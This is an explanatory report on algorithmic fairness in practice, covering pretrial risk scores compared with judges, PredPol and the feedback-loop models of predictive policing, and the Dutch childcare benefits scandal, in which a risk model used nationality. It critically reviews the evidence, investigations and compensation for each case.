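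Some proposals avoid the choice between the two original criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes one by Babic and Johnson King, who ask whether a decision-maker cares equally about each group. They treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unfairness. In the example with 100 people per group, the ratio is one to one in both groups despite their different base rates. In Broward it was about 1.5 to one for Black defendants and 0.8 to one for White defendants, so by this measure the labels erred towards caution for Black defendants and leniency for White defendants.

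According to the same entry, Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developer could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. Developers can act on this standard even when full equality is impossible. But it would not have settled the COMPAS dispute, because COMPAS ranked Black and White defendants by risk about equally well. It scored about 0.62 for each group on the kind of ranking test used for credit scores.

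### Comparing algorithms with judges

All of these criteria also apply to human decisions, so a court considering a score should ask whether the score would be fairer than its judges. This is hard to measure because a court learns whether a defendant stays out of trouble only if it releases them, just as a lender sees repayment only from people who get a loan. Researchers call this problem selective labels.

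Selective labels can also distort a model trained on past cases. The Carnegie Mellon notes give the hypothetical example of a court that almost always jails gang members and releases only those who can prove they have turned their lives around. In that court's records, gang membership could appear to reduce the risk of crime. A model trained on those records might recommend releasing gang members whom the judges had good reason to hold.

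Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who helped prove the theorem, worked with others on a way around this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They used data on about 750,000 defendants in New York City, where some judges release many more people than others despite seeing similar cases. The researchers could start with people whom lenient judges had released, and whose outcomes they therefore knew. An algorithm then chose which of these people to jail until the total share jailed matched a stricter judge's.

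In a simulation for the whole city, the algorithm could have reduced failures to appear in court by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no more failures to appear. It could have achieved either gain while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. Failures to appear are less vulnerable to biased policing than arrests are, because the court records them. These figures assume that judges would follow the algorithm, and the simulation had to estimate whether jailed defendants would have appeared in court if released.

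*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), by David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull, compares New York judges' release rates for Black and White defendants who would behave the same way if released. This comparison requires the average risk in each group, including the people whom judges had jailed. If a judge releases nearly everyone, the rate of misconduct among the people released is close to the rate for all defendants, so Arnold and colleagues extrapolated from the most lenient judges to estimate each group's average risk. They concluded that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates reflected unequal treatment of equally risky defendants, and they found signs of both racial bias and the use of race as a guide to risk.

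A companion paper, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), applied the same approach to a machine-learning model trained without race and found that it too discriminated against Black defendants. This is consistent with the New York simulation, because an algorithm can discriminate less than judges do and still discriminate. But the finding also depends on defining discrimination by comparing people who would behave the same way. That is close to comparing error rates, so a well-calibrated model will usually fail this test when base rates differ. Someone who accepts Hedden's argument would want further evidence before calling the model unfair.

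### What happened when courts adopted scores

Simulations cannot show how judges will respond to a score. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely related to what happens to people, and that researchers should study the organisations that use the algorithm.

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without cash bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that the law increased releases only slightly, and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override the default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar White defendants, a disadvantage that arose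 after the score was calculated.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave judges a risk assessment in some cases and withheld it in others. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) report in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* that the assessment's recommendations did not make judges' decisions about cash bail significantly more accurate. Automatically following the recommendations, or using a large language model of the time, would have produced worse decisions than the judges made. In a 2024 version of the paper, the researchers also found that the recommendations called for unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones.

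These results seem to favour judges, but *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, found that 90 per cent of judges in another US court system did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent of judges were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked.

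## Predictive policing and data that police activity creates

Some police forces use software to forecast where crime is likely so that they can send patrols there. The software relies on police records, but arrests are an imperfect guide to who has offended, as the dispute over pretrial scores showed. Officers also record more crime in the places they patrol, so if the software chooses those places, its forecasts affect the data used for later forecasts. The theory of this feedback loop is well developed, but field studies have found much weaker evidence of its effects, partly because officers often made little use of the forecasts.

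### From crime records to patrol orders

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed PredPol, one of the most widely used predictive policing programs, from a method for predicting earthquake aftershocks. The idea is that a burglary makes another one nearby more likely for a while. PredPol divides a city into 500-by-500-foot squares, each roughly a city block, and estimates a crime rate for each from the type, place and time of past crimes. It does not use race or any information about individuals.

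Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula for the predicted rate in area r at time t:

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

The background rate, μ_r, reflects how much crime the area usually has. Each earlier crime there, at time t_i, temporarily raises the predicted rate. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers, and ω sets how quickly the increase fades. If ω were 0.1 per day, half the increase would disappear within a week. Officers then receive a map of the highest-rated squares.

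Police record some crimes because victims or witnesses report them, and others because officers discover them on patrol. Only the records of discovered crimes depend directly on where officers go, so the feedback loop is stronger when those records make up more of the data.

### What the algorithm would have done in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. To judge the results, they estimated drug use without relying on police data. They built a synthetic population matching the city's demographics, then used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each small grid square.

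Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, mostly following population density, but two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. When Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011, it flagged the places that the police records already over-represented. Black people would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of White people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate. Yet estimated drug use was similar across these groups, and slightly higher among White people, according to an American Mathematical Society column.

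In that first simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would not change how much crime the police recorded. In a second, they added 20 per cent to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent officers, and fed the larger numbers back into it. The algorithm's predictions for the targeted squares rose further and further above those for the rest of the city. They assumed the 20 per cent increase, so the simulation illustrates how a feedback loop would work but does not measure a real one.

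According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol objected that it left drug crimes out of its forecasts because police can enforce drug laws selectively. In his dissertation, *Human in the Loop*, Isaac (2018) replied that he and Lum chose drug crimes because a survey offered an independent benchmark. He also cited emails in which a PredPol lobbyist offered drug-crime predictions to San Francisco's police. The study is good evidence that an algorithm will reproduce skewed records. It is weaker evidence about burglary, which victims often report themselves. The benchmark is also imperfect because it locates people who use drugs at home as well as those who buy or sell them on the street, where police are more likely to see them.

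### A feedback loop in an urn

Ensign and colleagues explained the loop with a simple mathematical model. Suppose a police force has one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to that district.
2. Return the ball to the urn.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

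Suppose the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, although both districts have the same crime rate. The officer goes to A with a probability of 60 per cent and to B with a probability of 40 per cent, and is equally likely to find a crime in either. The next discovery therefore makes the expected red share:

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 0.6

The same calculation applies after every discovery, so on average the record never moves towards the correct 50:50 split. In any single run, the share drifts and settles at a value drawn from a beta distribution with a mean of 0.6. Starting with 60 and 40 balls, it will usually settle between 0.5 and 0.7. With only 6 and 4 balls, it could easily end up below 0.4 or above 0.8, because each early discovery changes the share much more. An officer who instead chose the district by tossing a fair coin would eventually learn that the crime rates were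 equal.

A small difference in true crime rates has a larger effect. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a visit to A finds a crime 10 per cent of the time and a visit to B 11 per cent, the share of patrols going to B eventually approaches 100 per cent. By their standard, a fair allocation would give each district patrols in proportion to its crime, so B would get about 52 per cent. B gets more than that because it gains both from having more crime per visit and from the extra visits that result.

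The feedback loop can be very slow. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, the police in the model would typically have to record about 150,000 crimes before B received even two-thirds of the patrols. The loop works faster when the difference in crime rates is larger or when the system forgets old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions with the Oakland data. One district had 609 recorded incidents and another only 7, although estimated daily drug use was just 1.6 times as high in the first. The first district should have received 61 per cent of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving practically all of them.

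### Correcting the loop

One remedy based on the model is to discount crimes discovered in places that the police visit often. When an officer finds a crime, the force draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball is the other colour. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A, the force therefore discards 90 per cent of the crimes discovered in A and 10 per cent of those discovered in B.

Suppose that over 1,000 days the officer makes 900 visits to A and 100 to B, and finds a crime on a tenth of the visits to each, for 90 discoveries in A and 10 in B. After the correction, 9 remain from each, which matches the equal crime rates. If B's rate were 11 per cent, 9.9 would remain from B on average, so the record would also reflect a real difference. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

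A police force could apply this correction without access to the software's code, because the correction changes only the input data. When Ensign and colleagues tried it on a simulation of PredPol, the predictions fluctuated around the right shares instead of varying widely from run to run. But the force would have to record which crimes its officers had discovered and how likely the officers were to be there. The correction also assumes that officers in every district discover crime at its true rate. If they make arrests in one district for behaviour that they overlook in another, the discounted records will still be skewed.

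Crimes reported by the public weaken the loop because they arrive from both districts wherever the officer goes. Suppose that the public reports crime in proportion to its true rate and that the system gives reported and discovered incidents equal weight. In the long run, A's share of patrols, x, must equal its share of new records:

x = λ_A(1 + x) / [λ_A(1 + x) + λ_B(2 − x)]

Here λ_A and λ_B are the true crime rates. With rates of 10 and 11 per cent, B gets about 53.6 per cent of patrols, close to the fair 52.4 per cent and far from the 100 per cent in the model without public reports. With the estimated rates for Oakland's two most heavily recorded districts, the busier one gets about 60 per cent of patrols instead of 56.7. Ensign and colleagues correctly stress that reports do not remove the error, but the formula implies that reports can make it quite small.

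Much depends on whether people in different districts are equally willing to call the police, and the evidence conflicts. Isaac cites a study of US surveys from 1973 to 2005 in which non-white victims were less likely to report crimes. He also cites research finding that Milwaukee's minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. But a 2012 government report found that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely than others to report crimes, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). Public reports could therefore understate crime in some poor districts and overstate it in others.

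### Tests in the field

The best experiment took place in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 squares to patrol when they had spare time on duty. A random draw decided whether the PredPol algorithm or a human analyst chose the squares, and the officers did not know which. PredPol concentrated on burglary, car theft and theft from cars, using crimes reported to the police, so in theory the feedback loop should be fairly weak.

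*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examines the trial for ethnic bias in arrests. Across the divisions as a whole, the mix of Black, Latino and White people arrested was similar on days when the algorithm chose the patrol targets and days when analysts did. Inside the target squares, arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days, but those squares also had at least twice as much crime. Arrests per reported crime were lower in one division and not significantly different in the other two.

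The Black share of arrests inside the squares was about 56 per cent on algorithm days and 49 per cent on analyst days. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance with so few arrests (p = 0.40), but the trial could also have missed a real effect. It compared the algorithm with human analysts, who may have had their own biases, rather than with ordinary patrols, and it counted arrests but not stops or searches. Brantingham and Mohler helped found PredPol, although their paper describes several of these limits.

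Isaac reanalysed the arrests inside the squares and concluded that PredPol had significantly increased arrests of Black residents. The raw numbers rose in all three divisions, from 71 to 158 in the largest case. But Isaac converted them into arrests per 100,000 residents and then applied a test designed for counts. Black people made up only 3.4 per cent of one division's population, so converting its 2 and 9 arrests into rates produced far larger numbers, which made the evidence look stronger than it was. The reanalysis justifies a bigger trial but does not overturn the original result.

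The trial's effect on crime was also uncertain. At average levels of patrol, crime fell by 7.4 per cent with the algorithm's maps and 3.5 per cent with the analysts' maps, but Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. Isaac cites a randomised trial of another system in Shreveport, Louisiana, which found no significant change in property crime.

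PredPol's actual predictions fell unevenly on different groups. The Markup (2021) analysed 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for 38 US cities and counties, which the company had left on an unsecured server. In 20 of these places, most White residents lived in areas with fewer forecasts than the median area. The same was true of Black residents in only four places and Latino residents in seven. A study led by one of PredPol's founders had estimated that, in Indianapolis, Latino residents would receive two to four times as much patrolling as White residents. The study proposed a modified algorithm that reduced the disparity but predicted less accurately. PredPol did not adopt it, arguing that it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

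That argument has some force, because police who follow a map based on victims' calls will go to poor areas more often if more crime happens there. The Markup's comparison cannot separate this effect from bias in the records. The Markup also did not find that the forecasts changed what officers did. In the 11 places that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the forecast areas were about the same on days with and without a PredPol prediction.

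### Why police forces stopped

The Markup's later investigation compared 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes reported in 2018. It counted a forecast as correct if someone reported the predicted type of crime in the predicted square during a shift of more than 11 hours. Fewer than 100 forecasts met this standard. No system could have scored well, because the software issued about 80 forecasts a day in a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes of any type in one day. A fairer test would have compared PredPol's squares with squares chosen at random or by an analyst. Still, the result shows that a typical forecast gave an officer little reason to expect a crime.

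Plainfield's police say they never used the forecasts to direct patrols, and a captain said they dropped the software for that reason. In Elgin, Illinois, officers thought they could make similar predictions from their own experience, and the company warned that the program might not work well where crime was low. According to Isaac, officers in Burbank, California, complained that the software sent them to obvious places such as shopping centres, and once to the area around a police station, where people had come to file reports.

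Los Angeles, an early adopter, also struggled to show a benefit. *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, found that officers usually spent little time in the target areas, and that much of the recorded time came from cars that were out of service or driving past. It warned against drawing strong conclusions about the effect on crime. The department dropped PredPol in April 2020. Its chief blamed the cost during the pandemic, but a campaigner told BuzzFeed News that the real reason was community pressure.

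These accounts help explain why the runaway feedback loop has been easier to find in simulations than in cities. A forecast can distort the next day's records only if officers act on it and record what they find.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

In the United States, place-based forecasting has outlasted its best-known supplier. In 2023 Wired reported that PredPol, by then called Geolitica, would close at the end of the year, and The Markup reported that its customers were moving to a patrol-management product from SoundThinking. In July 2026 R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* still described predictive policing as one of the most debated strategies in the field. The Justice Department's retreat from disparate-impact rules in December 2025 removed one possible ground for challenging forecasts that do not use race but burden Black neighbourhoods, at least where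 a police force receives federal money.

Some newer programmes select people instead of places. In September 2026, Techdirt relayed a report by the news site 404 Media that US Border Patrol units were analysing Americans' financial activity and passing the results to local police, who then stopped drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

European Union law treats forecasts about people more strictly than forecasts about places. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or an assessment of their personality. The ban generally does not cover maps like PredPol's, which do not involve profiling individuals. The Act does not bind Britain, where the government has encouraged place-based prediction. In August 2025 it announced plans for an AI-assisted map, due by 2030, to show where crime is likely to occur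 in England and Wales. The Home Office's *The predictors of police demand* (2026) reviewed evidence on forecasting the need for police.

### Would the forecast work in a just society?

Even if a police force solved the feedback problem and its records matched the true pattern of crime, its forecasts might send more patrols to Black neighbourhoods because segregation and poverty had led to more crime there. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, ask whether this would be unfair. They compare such a forecast with a system of cameras, spread evenly across the city, that directs officers to violent crimes in progress. Both would send more police to the same neighbourhoods and expose more innocent residents there to mistaken stops, but many people find the forecast more troubling.

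Loi and colleagues argue that familiar accounts of fairness do not explain this reaction. A police force could adjust the two systems until their false positive rates were equal, and the forecast would still seem worse. Race influences the results of both systems by affecting where people live and how much crime they face, and both systems add a new burden to an old injustice, so neither feature explains why the forecast seems worse.

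Their test starts by identifying the mechanism that makes the evidence informative about the outcome and checking whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice. If it is, the next step is to imagine a similar world without the injustice and consider whether the evidence would still be informative. A camera would still show a robbery in a city that had never been segregated, but past crime would be a much weaker predictor of where future crime would happen, because crime would probably be spread more evenly. The forecast therefore fails the test, which counts against using it to justify burdens such as extra stops.

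Some forecasts pass the test because they would hold even in a just society. Crowds attract pickpockets to a busy station, drink leads to fights in a nightlife district, and a run of break-ins on one street is a good reason to expect another. Evidence that fails the test can still support helping residents. If past injustice explains why a neighbourhood has more crime, Loi and colleagues see that as an extra reason to give it better street lighting or mediation services.

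The test, unlike the urn model, shows why accurate data may not settle the argument about predictive policing. One objection is that nobody knows what a city would look like without its history of injustice. Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence is enough, and that people can be confident about how a camera works. This is convincing for cameras, but less so for crime records. Without segregation, crime might still cluster, though less, and past records would then keep part of their value. The test allows only a yes-or-no answer and includes no rule for such cases.

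Loi and colleagues object to PredPol because it relies on long-standing concentrations of crime. That describes the background rate in its formula, but the other part of the formula responds to recent crimes nearby, and they accept forecasts based on those. A single patrol order can depend on both parts, so it can be hard to say whether they would accept it. It can also be hard to say whether the patrol is a burden or a service. Loi and colleagues allow that officers who are there to help residents may count as support, so the same forecast could be acceptable or objectionable depending on what the police do when they arrive.

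## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

How much harm a risk score does depends on how officials treat the people it selects. In the Netherlands, a model selected childcare benefit claims for extra checks based partly on whether the parent was a Dutch citizen. Officials then applied rules under which a small mistake could cost a family a whole year's benefit, and many families fell deep into debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only one of the causes, and it had selected only a minority of the parents whom the state later recognised as victims.

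### Payment first, checks later

Childcare benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or have another daytime occupation. About 583,000 households receive it from Toeslagen, the benefits department, which belonged to the tax administration throughout the affair. Toeslagen pays an advance within eight weeks of a claim, before checking the details, and reclaims any excess later. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) calls this design a political choice that relied heavily on trust and left the system open to abuse (*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, 2020).

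From 2011, politicians pressed for tougher fraud control. The pressure grew with the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. In April 2013, Toeslagen began using a risk model for childcare and rent benefits. Toeslagen's director said the aim was to catch mistakes before payment, so that parents would not face large repayments after the year ended.

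### How the model scored claims

Every month, before Toeslagen paid out, the model gave new and changed claims a score between 0 and 1. It had learned from examples of correct and incorrect claims, and it gave higher scores to claims that more closely resembled the incorrect ones. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. Analysts and enforcement staff chose the indicators from experience, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), and the model set their weights from correlations. In principle, staff checked every childcare claim that scored above 0.8 and the highest-scoring ones below that.

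One indicator recorded whether the claimant was Dutch. Toeslagen needed to know about nationality, because foreign parents qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. An EU citizen must be on a municipal register, and most other foreigners need a residence permit. But the model had no indicator for registration or permits, so a foreign parent who met these requirements still counted as a higher risk. Alabama had made a similar mistake when it measured prison guards' height instead of their strength. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that Toeslagen could have used less intrusive information, and that the indicator was unlawful and discriminatory.

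The ministry stressed that foreign nationality alone could never lead to selection. It also argued that selected people had scored high on many indicators, so most would probably have stayed in the highest-risk group if one indicator had been different. That may be true of a typical selected parent, but someone just above the cut-off might not have been selected if their nationality had been different.

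Surviving records show that Toeslagen used the nationality indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax administration said the indicator had been in use since 2013. Toeslagen dropped it because nationality no longer helped to predict incorrect claims when analysts retrained the model.

### From an unanswered letter to a large debt

Employees, not the model, decided whether parents were entitled to the benefit, but they could not see which indicators had produced a high score, so they could not discount the effect of nationality. They usually asked for documents, and Toeslagen withheld payment on new claims in the meantime. Employees then reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the selected cases.

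The model's success rate looks high partly because many parents had not sent everything that Toeslagen wanted. Toeslagen later sampled old files for *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). Among 100 childcare benefits that staff had stopped after the model selected them, 88 parents had replied incompletely or not at all, and staff had sent only 6 of them a reminder. In some procedures, staff stopped the payment when they sent the reminder, although the law required them to wait until the reminder's deadline had passed. As with the IRS's unanswered audit letters, a missing reply could look like proof of a wrongful claim. Toeslagen used the outcomes of checks to retrain the model, so the model may also have learned to select people who struggle with official letters.

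Until October 2019, Toeslagen also applied the law strictly. If information was missing, or a parent had failed to pay a small part of their own contribution, staff could treat the whole claim as unjustified and reclaim the full benefit. Suppose a year of childcare cost €10,000, the state paid 90 per cent (€9,000), and the parent paid €900 of the remaining €1,000. Under a proportionate rule, the benefit would be 90 per cent of the €9,900 actually paid, or €8,910, and the parent would repay €90. Under the strict rule, the parent had to repay the full €9,000.

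The strict rule greatly increased the effect of unequal selection. A parent's expected loss is roughly:

expected loss = chance of selection × chance of a correction × sum reclaimed

Suppose that parents in two groups all make this mistake. The model selects 6 per cent of the first group and 1 per cent of the second for checks, and staff correct 65 per cent of the claims they check. Under the proportionate rule, the average loss is €3.51 in the first group and €0.59 in the second. Under the strict rule, it is €351 and €58.50. The first group's average loss is six times the second's under both rules, but the difference grows from about €3 to nearly €300.

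Toeslagen's debt collection made things worse. Parents who could not repay at once could ask for a repayment plan adjusted to their income, but the tax administration refused if it attributed the debt to "intent or gross negligence". Officials often applied this label with too little evidence, and in some periods a debt above a certain amount was enough. The size of the debt was poor evidence of intent, because the strict rule could turn a €90 mistake into a €9,000 debt. Of the 26,054 childcare claims the model selected, 3,085 (12 per cent) ended with the label, compared with about 1 per cent of the selected rent claims.

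Some parents fell below the subsistence level because the tax administration ignored what they could afford, and some faced forced collection. In some cases the label also led the tax administration to refuse to join a voluntary settlement of the family's debts.

### Harm from outside the model

Toeslagen treated parents much the same whether it selected them with the model or by other means. The 2024 study compared 1,200 files selected by the model with 1,200 selected in other ways. For childcare benefit, the comparison files were claims for large sums. The study found no sign that staff had handled the model's cases more harshly. Excluding files sampled because the parent was already a recognised victim, 146 of 500 childcare claimants in the model's group were later recognised as victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the comparison group.

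The study has important limits. Toeslagen's own employees reviewed the files, although two outside professors oversaw the work, and they did not judge whether the original decisions were right. They also sampled equal numbers of stopped, reduced and unchanged benefits from each group, so the study cannot show whether benefits were stopped more often in cases the model selected. But it suggests that the model mainly affected who was checked, and had less influence on how harsh the check was.

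By early 2024, the state had recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims. The model had selected about 5,500 of them, fewer than one in five, among the more than 80,000 people it selected for either benefit.

A team known as CAF brought others to Toeslagen's attention. From 2013 it looked for organised fraud, often focusing on nurseries and childminding agencies. If the team suspected an organisation, Toeslagen could check the parents who used it. Nextens, a tax information service, describes complaints from a nursery in Almere where half the parents had lost their benefit, almost all of them of foreign origin. Such a pattern can arise without anyone searching by origin if the suspected nursery mostly serves migrant families.

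But officials also searched by nationality. In January 2014, they retrieved data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had claimed a benefit since the start of 2013, including 6,047 people who had claimed childcare benefit. The search followed a report of false tax deductions by 120 to 150 people, linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not establish why a report about so few people had led to a search of so many. It also found an email proposing a list of claims by "ethnicity" to see whether anything looked strange. The tax administration said the writer had meant nationality.

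The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) disclosed that a screening team involved in starting the CAF investigations had added the model's scores to its assessments. This corrected the ministry's statement to parliament in December 2021 that the investigations had not used the model.

Blacklists could keep people under suspicion for years. The tax administration kept a register of fraud signals called FSV, and about half the people in it were also on a watchlist that sent all their later claims and changes to manual checks. The Ministry of Finance could not explain why officials had put some people on the watchlist and not others. The results of these checks became training examples for the model, and its first examples had come from FSV's predecessor. Old suspicions could therefore influence later selections through a feedback loop, as they could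 in predictive policing.

The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so the courts offered parents little protection. The government expected recovered money to cover the cost of the extra fraud control, which gave officials a reason to pursue large repayments.

### Who was selected

*Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2022), a government study, provides the best figures on the model's effects. It used data from 2015 to 2019 to compare parents whose claims the model selected and staff then checked with everyone who received childcare benefit.

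| | Selected claimants | All claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Claimant's average yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Average number of children | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Monthly working hours needed to justify the childcare claimed | 147 | 57 |
| Average distance from home to childcare | 1.4 km | 0.8 km |

These percentages imply that the model selected non-Dutch claimants at roughly six times the rate of Dutch ones. The ratio was similar for rent benefit, where 31 per cent of selected claimants and 7 per cent of all claimants were not Dutch.

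The disparity persisted after Toeslagen stopped using the nationality indicator for childcare benefit. In one month of 2019, after the change, 21.2 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring claimants were not Dutch, compared with 4.5 per cent of the rest. Other indicators could act as proxies for nationality, including the age of the claimant's citizen service number, which the model's documentation described as a way to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. The median age of the number was 2 years among selected childcare claimants and 28 years among all claimants.

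Income and family type may explain part of the difference by nationality. The government pointed out that people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and therefore risk the largest repayments. This is a reason to check them early, but the checks also need to be fair because these families can least afford a mistaken demand for repayment.

The figures cannot show how much each indicator contributed, because Toeslagen kept changing the indicators and their weights. They also cannot show whether foreign parents made more mistakes, because that would require checks on a random sample, like the IRS's research audits. The study recommended random samples or control groups for future models. The figures understate the number of people with a migration background, because the model counted anyone who held Dutch and another nationality as Dutch.

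### Investigations and the government's resignation

In July 2017 the tax administration told the data protection authority that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch claimants and did not use nationality to choose parents for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of Toeslagen admitted that these statements had been wrong or incomplete. In its July 2020 report, the authority found three unlawful uses of nationality: keeping data on the second nationalities of Dutch claimants, using nationality as an indicator in the model, and using it in searches for organised fraud. It judged the last two discriminatory.

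A parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") on 17 December 2020. It concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law (Kabinet, *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid*, 2024). In its response on 15 January 2021, the government called the affair a black page in the history of the Dutch state. It resigned the same day.

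The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million in December 2021 for using nationality unlawfully. In April 2022 it imposed a second fine of €3.7 million over FSV, after finding that staff had been told to consider people's nationality and appearance when assessing fraud risk. In May 2022 the government acknowledged that there had been institutional racism in the tax administration, mainly in connection with FSV. It used the term for processes, policies and rules that produce structural inequality between people of different origin, skin colour or religion. This definition, like NIST's definition of systemic bias, does not require conscious prejudice.

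A broader parliamentary inquiry published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") on 26 February 2024. It criticised the model because it lacked statistically relevant indicators and did not correct for bias, and said Toeslagen had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud. According to a speech in the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, the inquiry also found that officials had ignored warnings and that checks and balances had failed.

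### Compensation in 2026

The state pays at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000. In October 2026 the budget for the whole recovery operation was approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

The number of recognised victims may be a poor measure of how many people officials wronged. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the assessments and on internal emails and memos. It found that senior officials and politicians had ignored warnings about this problem, which also delayed help for people who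 had suffered real injustice. Parents who were wrongly recognised do not have to repay the compensation.

Many victims are still waiting for compensation for further losses. The government wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. Victims can either tell a foundation called SGH what happened, and it works out the damage, or list their losses on a government website, MijnHerstel. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the website can produce an offer within a month and SGH takes three times as long, but four in five victims choose SGH. In September 2026 SGH was completing about 300 cases a month and needed at least 675 to meet the target. In *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, the member of parliament Moinat (2026) cited a wait of 180 days before SGH started on a claim.

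The state may also owe more to victims' children. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held it liable for harm to one affected parent's children, according to the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

### How far was this bias without prejudice?

Investigators and critics disagree mainly about what to emphasise. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) argues that racial profiling was part of the model's design. The nationality indicator and the searches for Ghanaian claimants are strong evidence of direct discrimination. But the model cannot explain most of the harm, since it selected only a minority of the recognised victims. Amnesty's own *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls the model a small but important part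 of the scandal.

Others, notably the journalist Jesse Frederik, who wrote a book about the affair, put more weight on the strict law. On this view, lawmakers, officials and judges ruined families largely by following a harsh rule that few of them had thought through. Parents were treated similarly whether or not the model had selected them, which supports this view. The law does explain how a check could ruin a family. But even when a strict rule is applied equally to everyone who is checked, it does more damage to groups that are checked more often, and the law does not explain why foreign parents were so much more likely to be checked.

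The two parliamentary reports blame failures across the state, which is consistent with both explanations. Prejudice seems clearest in the instructions to judge people by their appearance. The motive for the nationality indicator is less clear: staff may have distrusted foreigners, or they may have wanted a quick test of eligibility and kept it because it seemed to predict mistakes. Either way, the model treated people differently because of their nationality, so the scandal is not a pure case of systemic bias. Yet a foreign family could end up in debt without any prejudice from the employee who asked for a missing payslip, the colleague who reclaimed the full benefit or the judge who upheld the decision.

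### Student-grant checks and indirect discrimination

Dutch checks on student grants are a clearer example of bias without an explicit criterion. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and an agency called DUO checks where they actually live. For about a decade until 2023, it used a risk profile based on students' type of course, age and distance from their parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents received higher risk scores. Staff then decided whom to investigate, often with a home visit.

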